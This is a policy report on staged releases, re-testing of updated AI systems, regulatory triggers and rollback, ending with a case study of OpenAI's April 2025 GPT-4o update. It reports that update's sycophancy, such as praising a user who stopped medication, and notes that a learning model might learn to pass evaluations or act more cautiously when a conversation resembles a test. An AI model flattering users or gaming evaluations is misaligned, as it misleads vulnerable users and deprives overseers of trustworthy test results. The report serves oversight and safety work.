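One bad conversation doesn't reveal whether the new version is worse than the old one, which may have had the same fault. To find out, the provider runs an A/B test with randomly assigned users and compares the rates. The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

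n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ is the new rate that the provider wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it catches a real rise of that size four times out of five.

For a rise from 1 to 2 harmful conversations per 100,000, the formula gives about 2.4 million conversations in each group. The old version would produce about 24 harmful conversations and the new one about 48. A reviewer can treat the difference as probably real if it exceeds twice the square root of the total number of harmful conversations. Here the difference is 24, and twice the square root of 72 is about 17.

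| Rise per 100,000 conversations | Conversations in each group | Expected harmful conversations, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5 | 0.3 million | 3 and 15 |
| From 1 to 2 | 2.4 million | 24 and 48 |
| From 1 to 1.5 | 7.8 million | 78 and 118 |
| From 1 to 1.1 | 165 million | 1,650 and 1,815 |

The first row is only approximate, because the formula works poorly with so few events.

If a service with a billion conversations a day gives the new version to 1% of its users, it collects 2.4 million conversations in under six hours. A service with a million a day would need 240 days at 1%, but only about five if it gave the new version to half its users. A small provider therefore has to expose a much larger share of its users to collect the same amount of data, or accept that it won't detect rare harms.

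These figures also assume that the provider recognises every harmful conversation. If its filters and user complaints catch only one in ten, it needs ten times as many conversations. Harm may also be concentrated among a few users, which makes the counts vary more by chance. If each affected user has five harmful conversations, the groups have to be about five times as large.

### Who goes first

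A large first stage can still miss a fault if it includes too few of the people the fault affects. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one out of 10,000 conversations with teenagers, who account for 10% of all conversations. Across the whole service, that is one in 100,000. If the first stage is mainly businesses and only 0.5% of its conversations involve teenagers, the rate falls to one in two million. The provider would then need six million conversations instead of 300,000 for a good chance of seeing at least one case.

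The Mythos partners were a suitable group for learning what the model could do to real software, but Anthropic could learn little from them about how it would treat someone in distress. Anthropic moved the tests of user wellbeing to an appendix of the system card because so few people would have access, which was reasonable for that release. But Anthropic could not rely on the partners' experience to assess such harms for the general release of a model of the same class. The partners had also begun using Mythos Preview before Anthropic had developed the safeguards on which Fable 5 would depend.

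The choice of early users also determines who benefits first. The launch partners included large technology companies and a bank, while power, water and healthcare became better represented only two months later, in June. After the suspension, a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while Anthropic negotiated access for others, including partners abroad. The programme had reached about 200 organisations, though Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

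Outsiders still benefited, because a partner that repairs a flaw in a widely used program protects everyone who installs the fix. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the restriction although he did not have access. On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme that security professionals could apply to join, with three levels of access. An application process is fairer than an invitation, as long as rejected applicants can find out why they were turned down.

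*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users. A board could include groups that a company might overlook, and reassure auditors who fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. It would need to work fast when defenders are waiting for access, and to have its own security expertise to judge applicants for a model like Mythos.

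### Harms that take months

Some harms take longer to develop than a stage lasts. A person who becomes dependent on a chatbot may begin by enjoying it, then talk to it every evening, and only after months stop seeing friends. If this takes three months, a one-week stage will end before anyone reaches that point, even with a hundred million users. User ratings won't help much either, since people who are becoming dependent may like the product very much.

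The provider has to follow people instead of counting conversations. Suppose one in 1,000 users of the old version becomes dependent within three months, and the provider wants to detect a rise to two in 1,000. The same formula gives about 23,500 users in each group. That is a small number for a popular chatbot, but the provider has to keep one group on the old version for three months and measure dependence in both groups, for example with a questionnaire. It will need more people to allow for those who leave or don't answer.

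A provider can do this without holding back the entire release for three months. It can widen access while a randomly chosen group stays on the old version, as long as it can still withdraw the feature if the comparison goes badly. Meanwhile, it can watch for early signs, such as rapidly growing use late at night. These signs are ambiguous because a student before an exam may show the same pattern.

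### When staging becomes a formality

A staged release protects people only if a bad result can stop the next step. Many plans specify who gets access and when, but not what would keep the next group out. Staff who find a problem then have to convince others that it is serious enough to stop the expansion, which continues unless they succeed.

Dates fixed in advance have a similar effect. OpenAI announced that Astra would reach paying users "in the coming days" before the first organisations had produced any results. It had tested the model extensively beforehand and may still have been prepared to stop. But a stage of a few days can reveal little beyond obvious failures, and an announced date makes customers expect the next step. A provider can avoid this by announcing the minimum length of a stage and the condition for ending it.

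As at a safety gate, a named person also needs the power to refuse wider access, even when the launch manager has already promised it. The US government stopped the release of Fable 5 three days after launch, in a letter that gave no details of its security concern. According to Anthropic, officials at first described the bypass only verbally, and there was no agreed standard for how serious a bypass had to be before a government should act. The order was therefore a poor substitute for a stopping rule agreed in advance.

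A workable rule for a new chatbot model might keep access at the current stage until each group has had 2.4 million conversations and reviewers have read every flagged one. The rollout would stop if the new version's excess of harmful conversations was greater than twice the square root of the total. Otherwise the head of safety would decide whether to widen access, and nothing would change until that person had signed. The rule should also allow an immediate stop after a single sufficiently grave event, such as the chatbot helping to plan a murder, without waiting for 48 cases.

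### Publishing the weights

Publishing the weights ends this process because the provider no longer runs the system. It cannot see conversations, cut off an abusive user or replace a faulty version on someone else's computer. Users can also weaken or remove the safety controls. Even if the provider limits downloads to approved researchers, it cannot stop one of them from passing on a copy. Large models need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them, but people can rent that hardware instead of buying it.

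A leak can end a staged release early. Solaiman recounts that in 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days into the hosted stage. A developer that relies on staging therefore has to protect its weights from the first day.

OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 first. It could not undo any of these releases, but it could study each model before deciding on the next. This works only if the small model shows what the large one can do, and a new ability may appear only at the larger size. Developers can get better evidence by hosting the full model first and testing what others could turn it into. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute ran this kind of test on GPT-2 by training it further on four sets of extremist texts, and found that it picked up each ideology relatively quickly.

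Publishing weights lets independent researchers examine a model closely and lets people adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. A developer can reasonably decide that these benefits outweigh the risks, but it has to decide once, for every later user. If it discovers a serious fault the following month, it can only publish a corrected model and ask people to switch.

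## Deciding which changes must pass the gate again

A provider that hosts its own model will usually change it again soon after the last group of users gets access. Testing every change as thoroughly as the first release would be expensive, and a provider that changes its chatbot every few days could not keep up if each change needed a week of testing. But if it tested none of its changes, the safety gate would protect people only until the first update. Someone therefore has to decide which changes matter enough to go through the gate again.

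### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on accuracy, human oversight, documentation and other matters. Under Article 43(4), the system "shall undergo a new conformity assessment procedure in the event of a substantial modification".

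Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into use that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter "the intended purpose for which the AI system has been assessed".

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, applies this definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

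- The retailer uses the software for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts the results between demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, without touching the code or the training data.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath with a newer one.

Whether a change needs a new assessment in these cases depends heavily on what the first assessment anticipated, so a provider has a reason to describe its future changes broadly. The exemption for systems that keep learning works similarly. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to such a system is not a substantial modification if it was "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appears in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory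 preamble, adds that the provider must have assessed these changes at that time.

For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. It can therefore write and approve its own list of permitted changes. A regulator can challenge that approval later, but by then people are already using the system.

A new assessment may not require retesting the whole system. The EU's general guide to its product rules, which CERRE summarises, says that makers need not repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect. A recruitment company that changes only its video analysis could reuse its tests of how the software reads CVs if it can show that the two functions are separate.

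The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the rules but did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exemption for learning systems. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to apply them.

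CERRE wants those guidelines to exclude routine updates from the definition, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, which supported or contributed to the series in which the report appeared, would all benefit from a lenient reading. The argument is still reasonable, since locking a medical algorithm can discourage its maker from repairing it in the same way.

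The guidelines also need to settle when a staged release counts as deployment. Trying an update on 1% of users could be research on a new version or deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate route for such tests, with a registered plan, oversight and the informed consent of participants. CERRE finds no equivalent route for general-purpose models. A cautious provider of a high-risk system would decide whether an update is substantial before releasing it to the first 1% of users.

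### Rules for general-purpose models

Most consumer chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, so they usually have no conformity assessment to compare a later version against. The EU regulates the general-purpose model inside the chatbot separately.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if modifying it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to take more than 10^25. If the original figure is unknown, the company uses a third of the Act's threshold instead. For models that may pose systemic risks, that threshold is 10^25 operations.

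The rule is easy to apply because a company can estimate the computing power before it starts. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a short fine-tuning run can weaken a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing power originally used. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the guideline mainly covers fine-tuning and omits many changes to the software around the model. The guideline also does little to constrain the original provider, since the Commission treats a provider's later training of its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

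The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, takes a better approach. A signatory with one of the most advanced models sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to think something has materially undermined this explanation. Further post-training, new tools, more computing power per answer or a serious incident might do so. If the provider is making the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed.

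This rule can apply to a change in any part of the system, because it depends on whether the original safety argument still holds. However, it covers only severe, large-scale risks, and the provider makes the first judgement.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

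The developer thus sets its own threshold, though outsiders can read it and complain if it is absurd. One company could count any new ability in biology, while another could count only a model released under a new name. Letting companies set the threshold avoids writing a fixed technical standard into law, but it makes their reports hard to compare. SB 53 also requires only a report and does not require the model to pass a new test.

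### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

The maker of an AI-enabled medical device can ask the FDA to approve future changes along with the device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (reissued August 2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact.

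A hypothetical device checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs so that a radiologist can read the urgent ones first. The authorised version finds 92% of collapsed lungs.

| Part of the plan | What the maker writes |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the model up to four times a year on X-rays from more hospitals and machines. No new diseases and no patients under 18. |
| Protocol | Test each version on 1,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without, none of which the model has trained on. Allow for chance by using the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. It must be at least 90% for collapsed lungs found, and at least 88% for other X-rays correctly left unflagged. On each type of machine, the model must find at least 88% of collapsed lungs. |
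| Impact assessment | Training on new machines could make the model worse on old ones. The separate limit for each type of machine guards against this. Every version must meet the same limits, however many came before it. |

Suppose the first retrained version finds 930 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs, or 93%. The confidence interval runs from 91.4% to 94.6%, so the version passes. It also correctly leaves 905 of the other X-rays unflagged, and the lower end of the confidence interval for that result is 88.7%, so it passes there too. But 200 of the collapsed lungs are on images from portable machines, and the new version finds only 170 of those, or 85%.

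The maker can't release this version under the plan, even though it finds more collapsed lungs overall than the one on sale. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and an average would have hidden that the new version does worse on these patients. The failure is unlikely to be bad luck, because a version that really found 92% of cases on portable machines would miss the 88% limit only about 2% of the time.

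The maker can train another version and try again, but the plan should limit the number of attempts, as any safety gate should. To include children, the maker has to go back to the FDA. The EU's exemption for most listed high-risk uses differs mainly in that no outside body reviews the plan before the provider relies on it.

A plan like this covers the maker's changes to the software but not changes in the patients. Babic and colleagues raised this as one of their objections to relying on plans instead of continuous monitoring.

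### Software updates in cars

UN Regulation 156 covers cars and other vehicles that receive software updates from their makers after sale. The European Union has applied it to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The maker must have a software update management system, a set of procedures for identifying, checking and recording updates. An approval authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

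Before each update, the maker must work out whether it will affect any system covered by the vehicle's approval, such as the brakes or steering. The maker must also record whether the update adds or alters functions that were not there when the authority approved the vehicle. An update that affects the approval needs an extension or a new approval before release, but an update to the music player normally needs neither. The approved software for a system can carry an identification number, which the maker changes when an update leads to a new or extended approval. An inspector can read this number from the car and check it.

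The authority doesn't have to examine every update, because it has already examined how the maker sorts them. This would suit AI companies, which make far too many changes for a regulator to review individually. But a chatbot is harder than a car to divide into parts that affect safety and parts that don't. A change to a car's music player usually can't affect the brakes, whereas a sentence added to a system prompt to make a chatbot friendlier can also make it more likely to agree with a delusion.

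### Triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders could not connect any provider's safety evaluation to the model that provider was serving. They also propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a dangerous ability that was absent before | Repeat the full evaluation |
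| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set distance, for example in their meaning or in how reliably they follow a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, router, tools, tokenizer (which splits text into pieces) or the computing power allowed per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

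The component trigger needs no measurement, so a provider cannot avoid it by arguing that a new filter makes little difference. The provider must run tests to know whether either of the other two triggers has been met. In practice, under the proposal the provider would run a short automatic test after every change, and a full evaluation only when that test finds something.

The preprint leaves open how to choose the thresholds, and this is its weak point. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist thresholds because they would add costs and increase exposure to audits. They also warn that a provider could tune its system to do well on the fixed tests while the system's behaviour drifts in ways the tests don't cover. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it.

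Some changes matter to users even if they are too small to need a new evaluation. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, discuss an expert who gives a system the same input as before, gets a different answer and cannot tell why. Suppose a nurse has learned over a year that a hospital's warning system tends to raise false alarms after surgery. An update corrects this, but the nurse still discounts the system's warnings and may miss a patient who needs help.

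If everybody were told about every update, busy people would stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for disclosure within the range of behaviour that the original assessment allows. A change that takes the system outside this range goes back for assessment. If a change stays within the range but affects how someone should use the system, the people concerned are told about it in a form they can use. The nurse might see one line on the screen saying that warnings after surgery are now more reliable, while the hospital's technical staff could get the full test results.

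This is a good rule for a hospital, where the maker knows who the users are and what they do with the system. It is harder to apply to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because a change that is trivial for a programmer may matter a great deal to somebody who talks to the chatbot every night.

### Six changes under the rules

The table shows how the rules might treat six changes to a popular chatbot, assuming that its provider has signed the Code of Practice and that SB 53 covers its model. The second column instead assumes that the same change happens in a high-risk system and that the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment. The entries are interpretations, and a regulator could disagree with them.

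| Change | EU AI Act, in a high-risk system | Code of Practice and SB 53 | Abraham and Bucknall's triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt edit** that makes the chatbot warmer | New assessment only if it affects compliance, for instance by making the answers less accurate | Probably nothing | Component: disclose |
| **Looser filter** for conversations about self-harm | Probably a new assessment, since it weakens a safeguard | Probably nothing, though a looser filter for biological weapons should count under the Code | Component: disclose. Capability: re-test if refusals change enough |
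| **Post-training refresh** using recent user ratings | New assessment if accuracy or bias shifts enough to affect compliance | Counts only if it materially changes a severe risk, or meets the developer's own definition | Capability or drift, if it passes a threshold; otherwise nothing |
| **New tool** that makes payments | Probably a new assessment, since the function brings new risks | Counts if it materially changes a severe risk | Component: disclose |
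| **Router change** that sends more questions to a smaller model | New assessment if accuracy falls far enough | Probably nothing | Component: disclose |
| **Persistent memory** of past conversations | Depends on what the system does with the memories | Probably nothing | Not on the list by name, but arguably a form of retrieval |

The second column doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot, because it isn't a high-risk system. The Commission's one-third rule doesn't apply to any of the six changes, because five involve no training and the sixth, the refresh, is a small amount of training by the original provider. The FDA's plans and Regulation 156 cover other products.

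The warmer prompt, the looser self-harm filter, the router change and persistent memory can therefore fall outside every binding rule in this comparison. The refresh and the payment tool usually can too, unless they affect a severe risk. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was a post-training change of this kind, and nobody claimed it made the model better at building weapons. Under the preprint's proposal, the update might have set off the drift trigger, which would only have required OpenAI to update its documentation.

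A chatbot can also move into a high-risk use without any update. CERRE describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Some personnel staff start using it to summarise CVs, and a few ask it to compare candidates. It is unclear at what point this becomes a high-risk use, and a provider that monitors only its own software will not notice the new use.

Providers can fill much of this gap voluntarily. They could sensibly run a short, fixed set of safety tests on every change, including prompt edits. A change to a filter, tool or memory feature would also need tests for any new danger it creates, such as a web page designed to trick the chatbot into making a payment. A change would go through the full gate if the short tests show a large shift or if it invalidates part of the original safety case. If staff can't agree whether a change needs the full gate, it should go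 through it.

### Small changes that add up

A trigger for re-testing can fail even if the provider measures every update correctly. Suppose a fully tested chatbot refuses 98% of harmful requests in a fixed test, and each of the next twelve updates lowers this by one percentage point. The provider has promised a full re-test after any drop of three points. If it compares each update only with the one before, it never has to re-test, even though the refusal rate falls to 86%.

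| Version | Harmful requests refused | Drop from the previous version | Drop from the last fully tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully tested version | 98% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 97% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Update 2 | 96% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Update 3 | 95% | 1 point | 3 points, so the trigger fires |
| Update 12 | 86% | 1 point | 12 points, if nobody has re-tested |

If the provider compares each update only with its predecessor, the trigger never fires. The chatbot ends up complying with 14% of harmful requests instead of 2%, and each team can truthfully say that its update made little difference. If the provider compares each update with the last fully tested version, the trigger fires at the third update.

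Random variation in test results makes the first method worse. With the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power as for a staged release, the provider needs about 3,800 test requests per version to detect a drop from 98% to 97%, but only about 600 to detect a drop from 98% to 95%. A provider that runs 600 requests per version will often find no statistically significant change from one version to the next, although the total change is large and easy to detect.

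The gate also needs a fixed limit. After a full test, update 3 becomes the new point of comparison, and the trigger fires again at updates 6, 9 and 12. If reviewers only require each new version to be nearly as good as the last one they passed, the refusal rate can still fall to 86% in four larger steps. If the gate requires a refusal rate of at least 95%, update 3 barely passes and update 6 fails at 92%.

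The legal definitions only partly deal with this. The EU's test rightly refers back to the original conformity assessment, but a provider that judges each small update harmless may never assess their combined effect. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office could require a periodic check of whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification, though it notes that this would add to providers' costs. A yearly check would be too slow for the chatbot in the example if its provider released an update every month. Comparing every update with the last tested version takes little more work than comparing it with the previous one, since the provider can keep the old results.

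Changes can also accumulate across several systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates how risky an operation will be, and two others use its score, one to suggest anaesthetic doses and the other to set the level at which a ward alarm sounds. The first vendor recalibrates its system, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Its change plan covers the update, but the alarm was designed around the old scores and may now warn too late. No vendor has made a substantial modification, and the alarm's vendor has changed nothing. Only the hospital can test the four systems together, so the first vendor has to tell it about the update before the new scores reach the ward.

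### Systems that learn in use

When a model's weights change with every conversation, there are no separate updates to compare. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes "drift bounds", under which a system must be evaluated again if it moves beyond a measurable distance from its evaluated state. The system is thus compared continuously with its last fully tested version.

For example, a provider could save a copy of the weights every night and run 600 harmful requests on the copy. If the refusal rate fell three points below the level in the last full evaluation, the system would stop learning, and the provider would restore an earlier copy or start a new evaluation. The Initiative warns that a learning model might learn from the evaluations and become better at passing them without becoming safer. Running the tests on a separate copy and deleting it afterwards would avoid that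 problem, but the live model could still learn to behave more cautiously whenever a conversation resembles a test.

A nightly test may also miss new abilities. In one of the Initiative's scenarios, the imaginary coding assistant CodeBot learns how to exploit software flaws by talking to security researchers for six months. It might still refuse the same test requests as before, but give much more dangerous help to someone who gets past the refusal. The provider therefore has to test the model's abilities as well as its refusals.

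Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new. Because a model stores its safety training in the same weights as everything else, it could forget when to refuse while learning a team's coding style. Ordinary updates carry this risk too, but to a lesser degree. The Initiative suggests keeping the parts that encode safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn, and logging what the model has learned so that investigators can trace a fault.

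It also suggests examining the model's internal workings. If researchers knew which 50 features of a network produced refusals, they could check those features after every batch of learning, perhaps before any change showed up in the model's answers. But current methods describe a network that isn't changing, and nobody has a mature way to track its features as it learns. For now a provider would have to rely on behavioural tests, which are incomplete.

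The EU's exemption could cover a high-risk system of this kind if the provider set limits on its learning at the first assessment and the system stayed within them. A useful description of a planned change would specify what the system may learn from, which results must not get worse by more than a set amount, and what happens when the system reaches a limit. A description such as "The model will learn from users" would permit almost anything.

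### Whether advance plans can suit chatbots

The X-ray plan works because the device does only one task. A panel of radiologists can establish whether a lung has collapsed, and the maker can list the few kinds of changes it expects to make. A general-purpose chatbot writes poems, explains tax forms and comforts grieving people. No single test set covers all of this, and a panel would often disagree about the right answer. The provider also can't list next year's features in advance, since some will depend on abilities that the next model turns out to have.

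A plan for the whole chatbot would therefore be either too narrow to be much use or so broad that it approved everything. Plans could still work for particular parts. A provider might get advance approval to retrain its self-harm filter every week, provided that each version catches at least 99% of the dangerous conversations in a test set and wrongly blocks no more than 0.5% of the harmless ones. The test set would need new examples regularly. Such an approval would let the provider repair the filter in days but not loosen it.

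Chatbots with a narrow purpose are better candidates. A bank's help-desk chatbot answers questions about accounts and fees, and the bank knows the correct answers. Its plan could let new fee documents and small prompt edits go live without passing the full gate again, provided the chatbot still answers 99% of a fixed set of questions correctly and never makes a payment without the customer's approval. Adding a payment tool or replacing the underlying model would still require the full gate.

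For the rest of a general-purpose chatbot, a regulator could borrow more from Regulation 156 than from the FDA. It could audit how the provider sorts its changes and then inspect a random sample of those the provider classed as minor. If the sample included something like the GPT-4o update, the provider would have to tighten its rules and re-test other changes it had sorted in the same way. These inspections would catch some mistakes only after they had reached users, so they would not replace the short tests before each release. But they would give staff a reason not to call a change minor just to meet a launch date.

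## Shipping an update, detecting trouble and rolling back

A provider that has decided how thoroughly to test a change still has to get it to users in a way that lets engineers notice a fault and reverse it. The usual order is:

1. Check the new version for things that used to work and no longer do.
2. Run it beside the old version on real messages, without showing users its answers.
3. Give it to a small percentage of users.
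4. Compare their results with everyone else's.
5. Stop the rollout if the results meet a condition that somebody wrote down beforehand.
6. If a fault has reached users, restore the old version.
7. Publish an account of what happened.

Under *Statement 35* of an Australian government standard for AI, agencies must phase their roll-outs and follow change-management practices. These typically include recording the reason for an update and checking whether a supplier's model updates itself and whether the agency can switch that off. If it can't, the agency may receive an update before testing it.

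### Tests before users see the change

A regression is a fault that the old version did not have. To look for regressions, engineers replay saved conversations through both versions and compare the two grades for each conversation. In an invented example with 2,000 conversations, 40 get a worse grade from the new version and 15 get a better one. If the update made no overall difference, each of the 55 changed grades would be as likely to go up as down, and a split this uneven would happen only about once in a thousand tries. The pass rate alone would show a drop of only 1.25 percentage points, which may not look alarming. The comparison also gives engineers 40 specific conversations to read.

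The next step is a shadow deployment, in which the new version receives live messages but its answers go only to a log. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the networking company Cisco does this with filters that protect chatbots from attack. Cisco never alters a released filter. It installs the new one alongside the old one, studies where the two disagree, and then gradually moves customers to the new one. This takes days to weeks for a filter based on machine learning. A simple rule that matches the text of a known attack can go out sooner, because its effects are easier to predict.

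Suppose an old and a new filter both run on the same million messages. The old one flags 1,000 and the new one 1,400, with 900 in common. To judge whether the 40% rise in flags is an improvement, reviewers need to read only the 600 messages on which the filters disagree. If 450 of the 500 that only the new filter flagged turn out to be harmless, the new filter would catch 50 attacks that the old one missed but block 450 more legitimate messages. It may also miss up to 100 attacks that the old one caught.

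Shadow running suits filters better than chatbots. The user is replying to the old version's answers, so the log can't show how a conversation with the new version would have gone. A chatbot that becomes more flattering over 30 turns may look normal when each answer is checked separately. The shadow copy of an agent also must not actually use its tools, or the customer could pay for the same flight twice.

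### A small share of users, and when to stop

A canary release works better when the provider assigns people, rather than individual messages, to the new version, because then nobody switches versions mid-conversation and slow effects have time to appear. The provider needs more people to detect rarer harms.

*Statement 36* of the Australian standard recommends automatic rollback for critical failures that the agency has defined in advance, and leaves other failures to people. This is a sensible division, since software can count crashes and react within seconds but is much worse at judging whether a chatbot's tone has become unhealthy. The rules for a chatbot update might look like this, with invented thresholds:

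| Signal | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many errors as the old version for five minutes | Roll back | Software |
| Refusals rise by half within an hour | Stop adding users | Software, then the engineer on duty |
| More harmful conversations than the limit allows | Roll back | Head of safety |
| Three testers independently dislike the tone | Stop adding users and write a test for the suspected fault | Head of safety |
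| One payment without the user's approval | Switch off the payment tool | Engineer on duty, without asking anyone |

Automatic limits can also be too tight. If chance variation keeps cancelling good updates, staff will start switching the limits off.

### Restoring the old version

Alenezi argues that engineers should roll back the whole configuration, not the model alone. If an update included a new model and a search index built for it, restoring only the old model would leave it with an index it can't use properly. Stored data can cause similar trouble if the new version saves users' memories in a format that the old version cannot read.

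Rollback is fastest while the old version is still running. When an update has reached only 1% of users, the old version still serves the other 99%, so engineers only have to redirect a little traffic. After a full rollout, they may have to load the old version back onto thousands of machines while people are using the service.

Sometimes the old version is also unsafe, for example because the update had closed a security hole. The provider can then switch to what Alenezi calls a fallback, such as a simpler model, a set of fixed rules or stored answers. This makes the product worse for a while. A help desk might only be able to give its opening hours, for example, but that is better than leaking account numbers.

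### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's two posts about its sycophantic GPT-4o update are the most detailed public account of a faulty chatbot update. OpenAI builds its updates by trying many small training changes separately, then combining them into one model and evaluating it for launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One was an extra reward signal based on users' ratings.

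Each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Changes that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful one, as a simple calculation shows. The numbers here are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights for the signals. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest answer 7 and the flattering one 9.

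| Weight of main signal / user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% / 20% (any one change) | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| 40% / 60% (three changes together) | 7.4 | 7.8 |

With any one of the changes, training still favours honesty. With all three, it favours flattery.

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests could block a release, but they focused on harm by malicious users and on answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and they did not block launches directly. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour.

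The automated results and the A/B test generally looked good. Experienced staff also chatted with the updated model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

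| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving; changed the system prompt late at night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback, after around 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its longer explanation |

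Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected users' reports from those days. In one, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. In another, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

### Which step would have caught it

A regression test for sycophancy probably would have caught the problem. The replies that users shared were so extreme that a small test could have shown the difference. If the old version flattered users in 5% of test conversations and the new one in 20%, fewer than 100 conversations with each version would usually reveal it. OpenAI didn't have to write the test from scratch, since anyone can download the sycophancy datasets that Georgetown Law points to.

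A longer A/B test that measured the same things would only have confirmed that people liked the flattery. In its first post, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Reviewers might have noticed the problem by checking a sample of conversations for bad advice. A shadow run might also have revealed it, if someone had graded the answers for sycophancy.

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the human testers. OpenAI did give the testers' impressions too little weight, but letting any uneasy tester veto a launch would also block many good updates. When testers are uneasy but can't explain why, a better rule is to delay the launch until someone has turned their concern into a test. The testers say which answers bothered them, and a colleague writes 100 similar prompts and runs them on both versions. OpenAI could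 have waited two more days for this, since a new personality was not urgent.

OpenAI could also have released the new reward signal separately. When several changes ship in one update, engineers can't easily tell which one caused a fault, and a rollback removes the useful changes along with the bad one.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even without perfect measurements, and to take its testers' impressions more seriously. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

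In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had done any of this. OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the April update, which OpenAI did not say in either of its posts. Some evidence has appeared since then.

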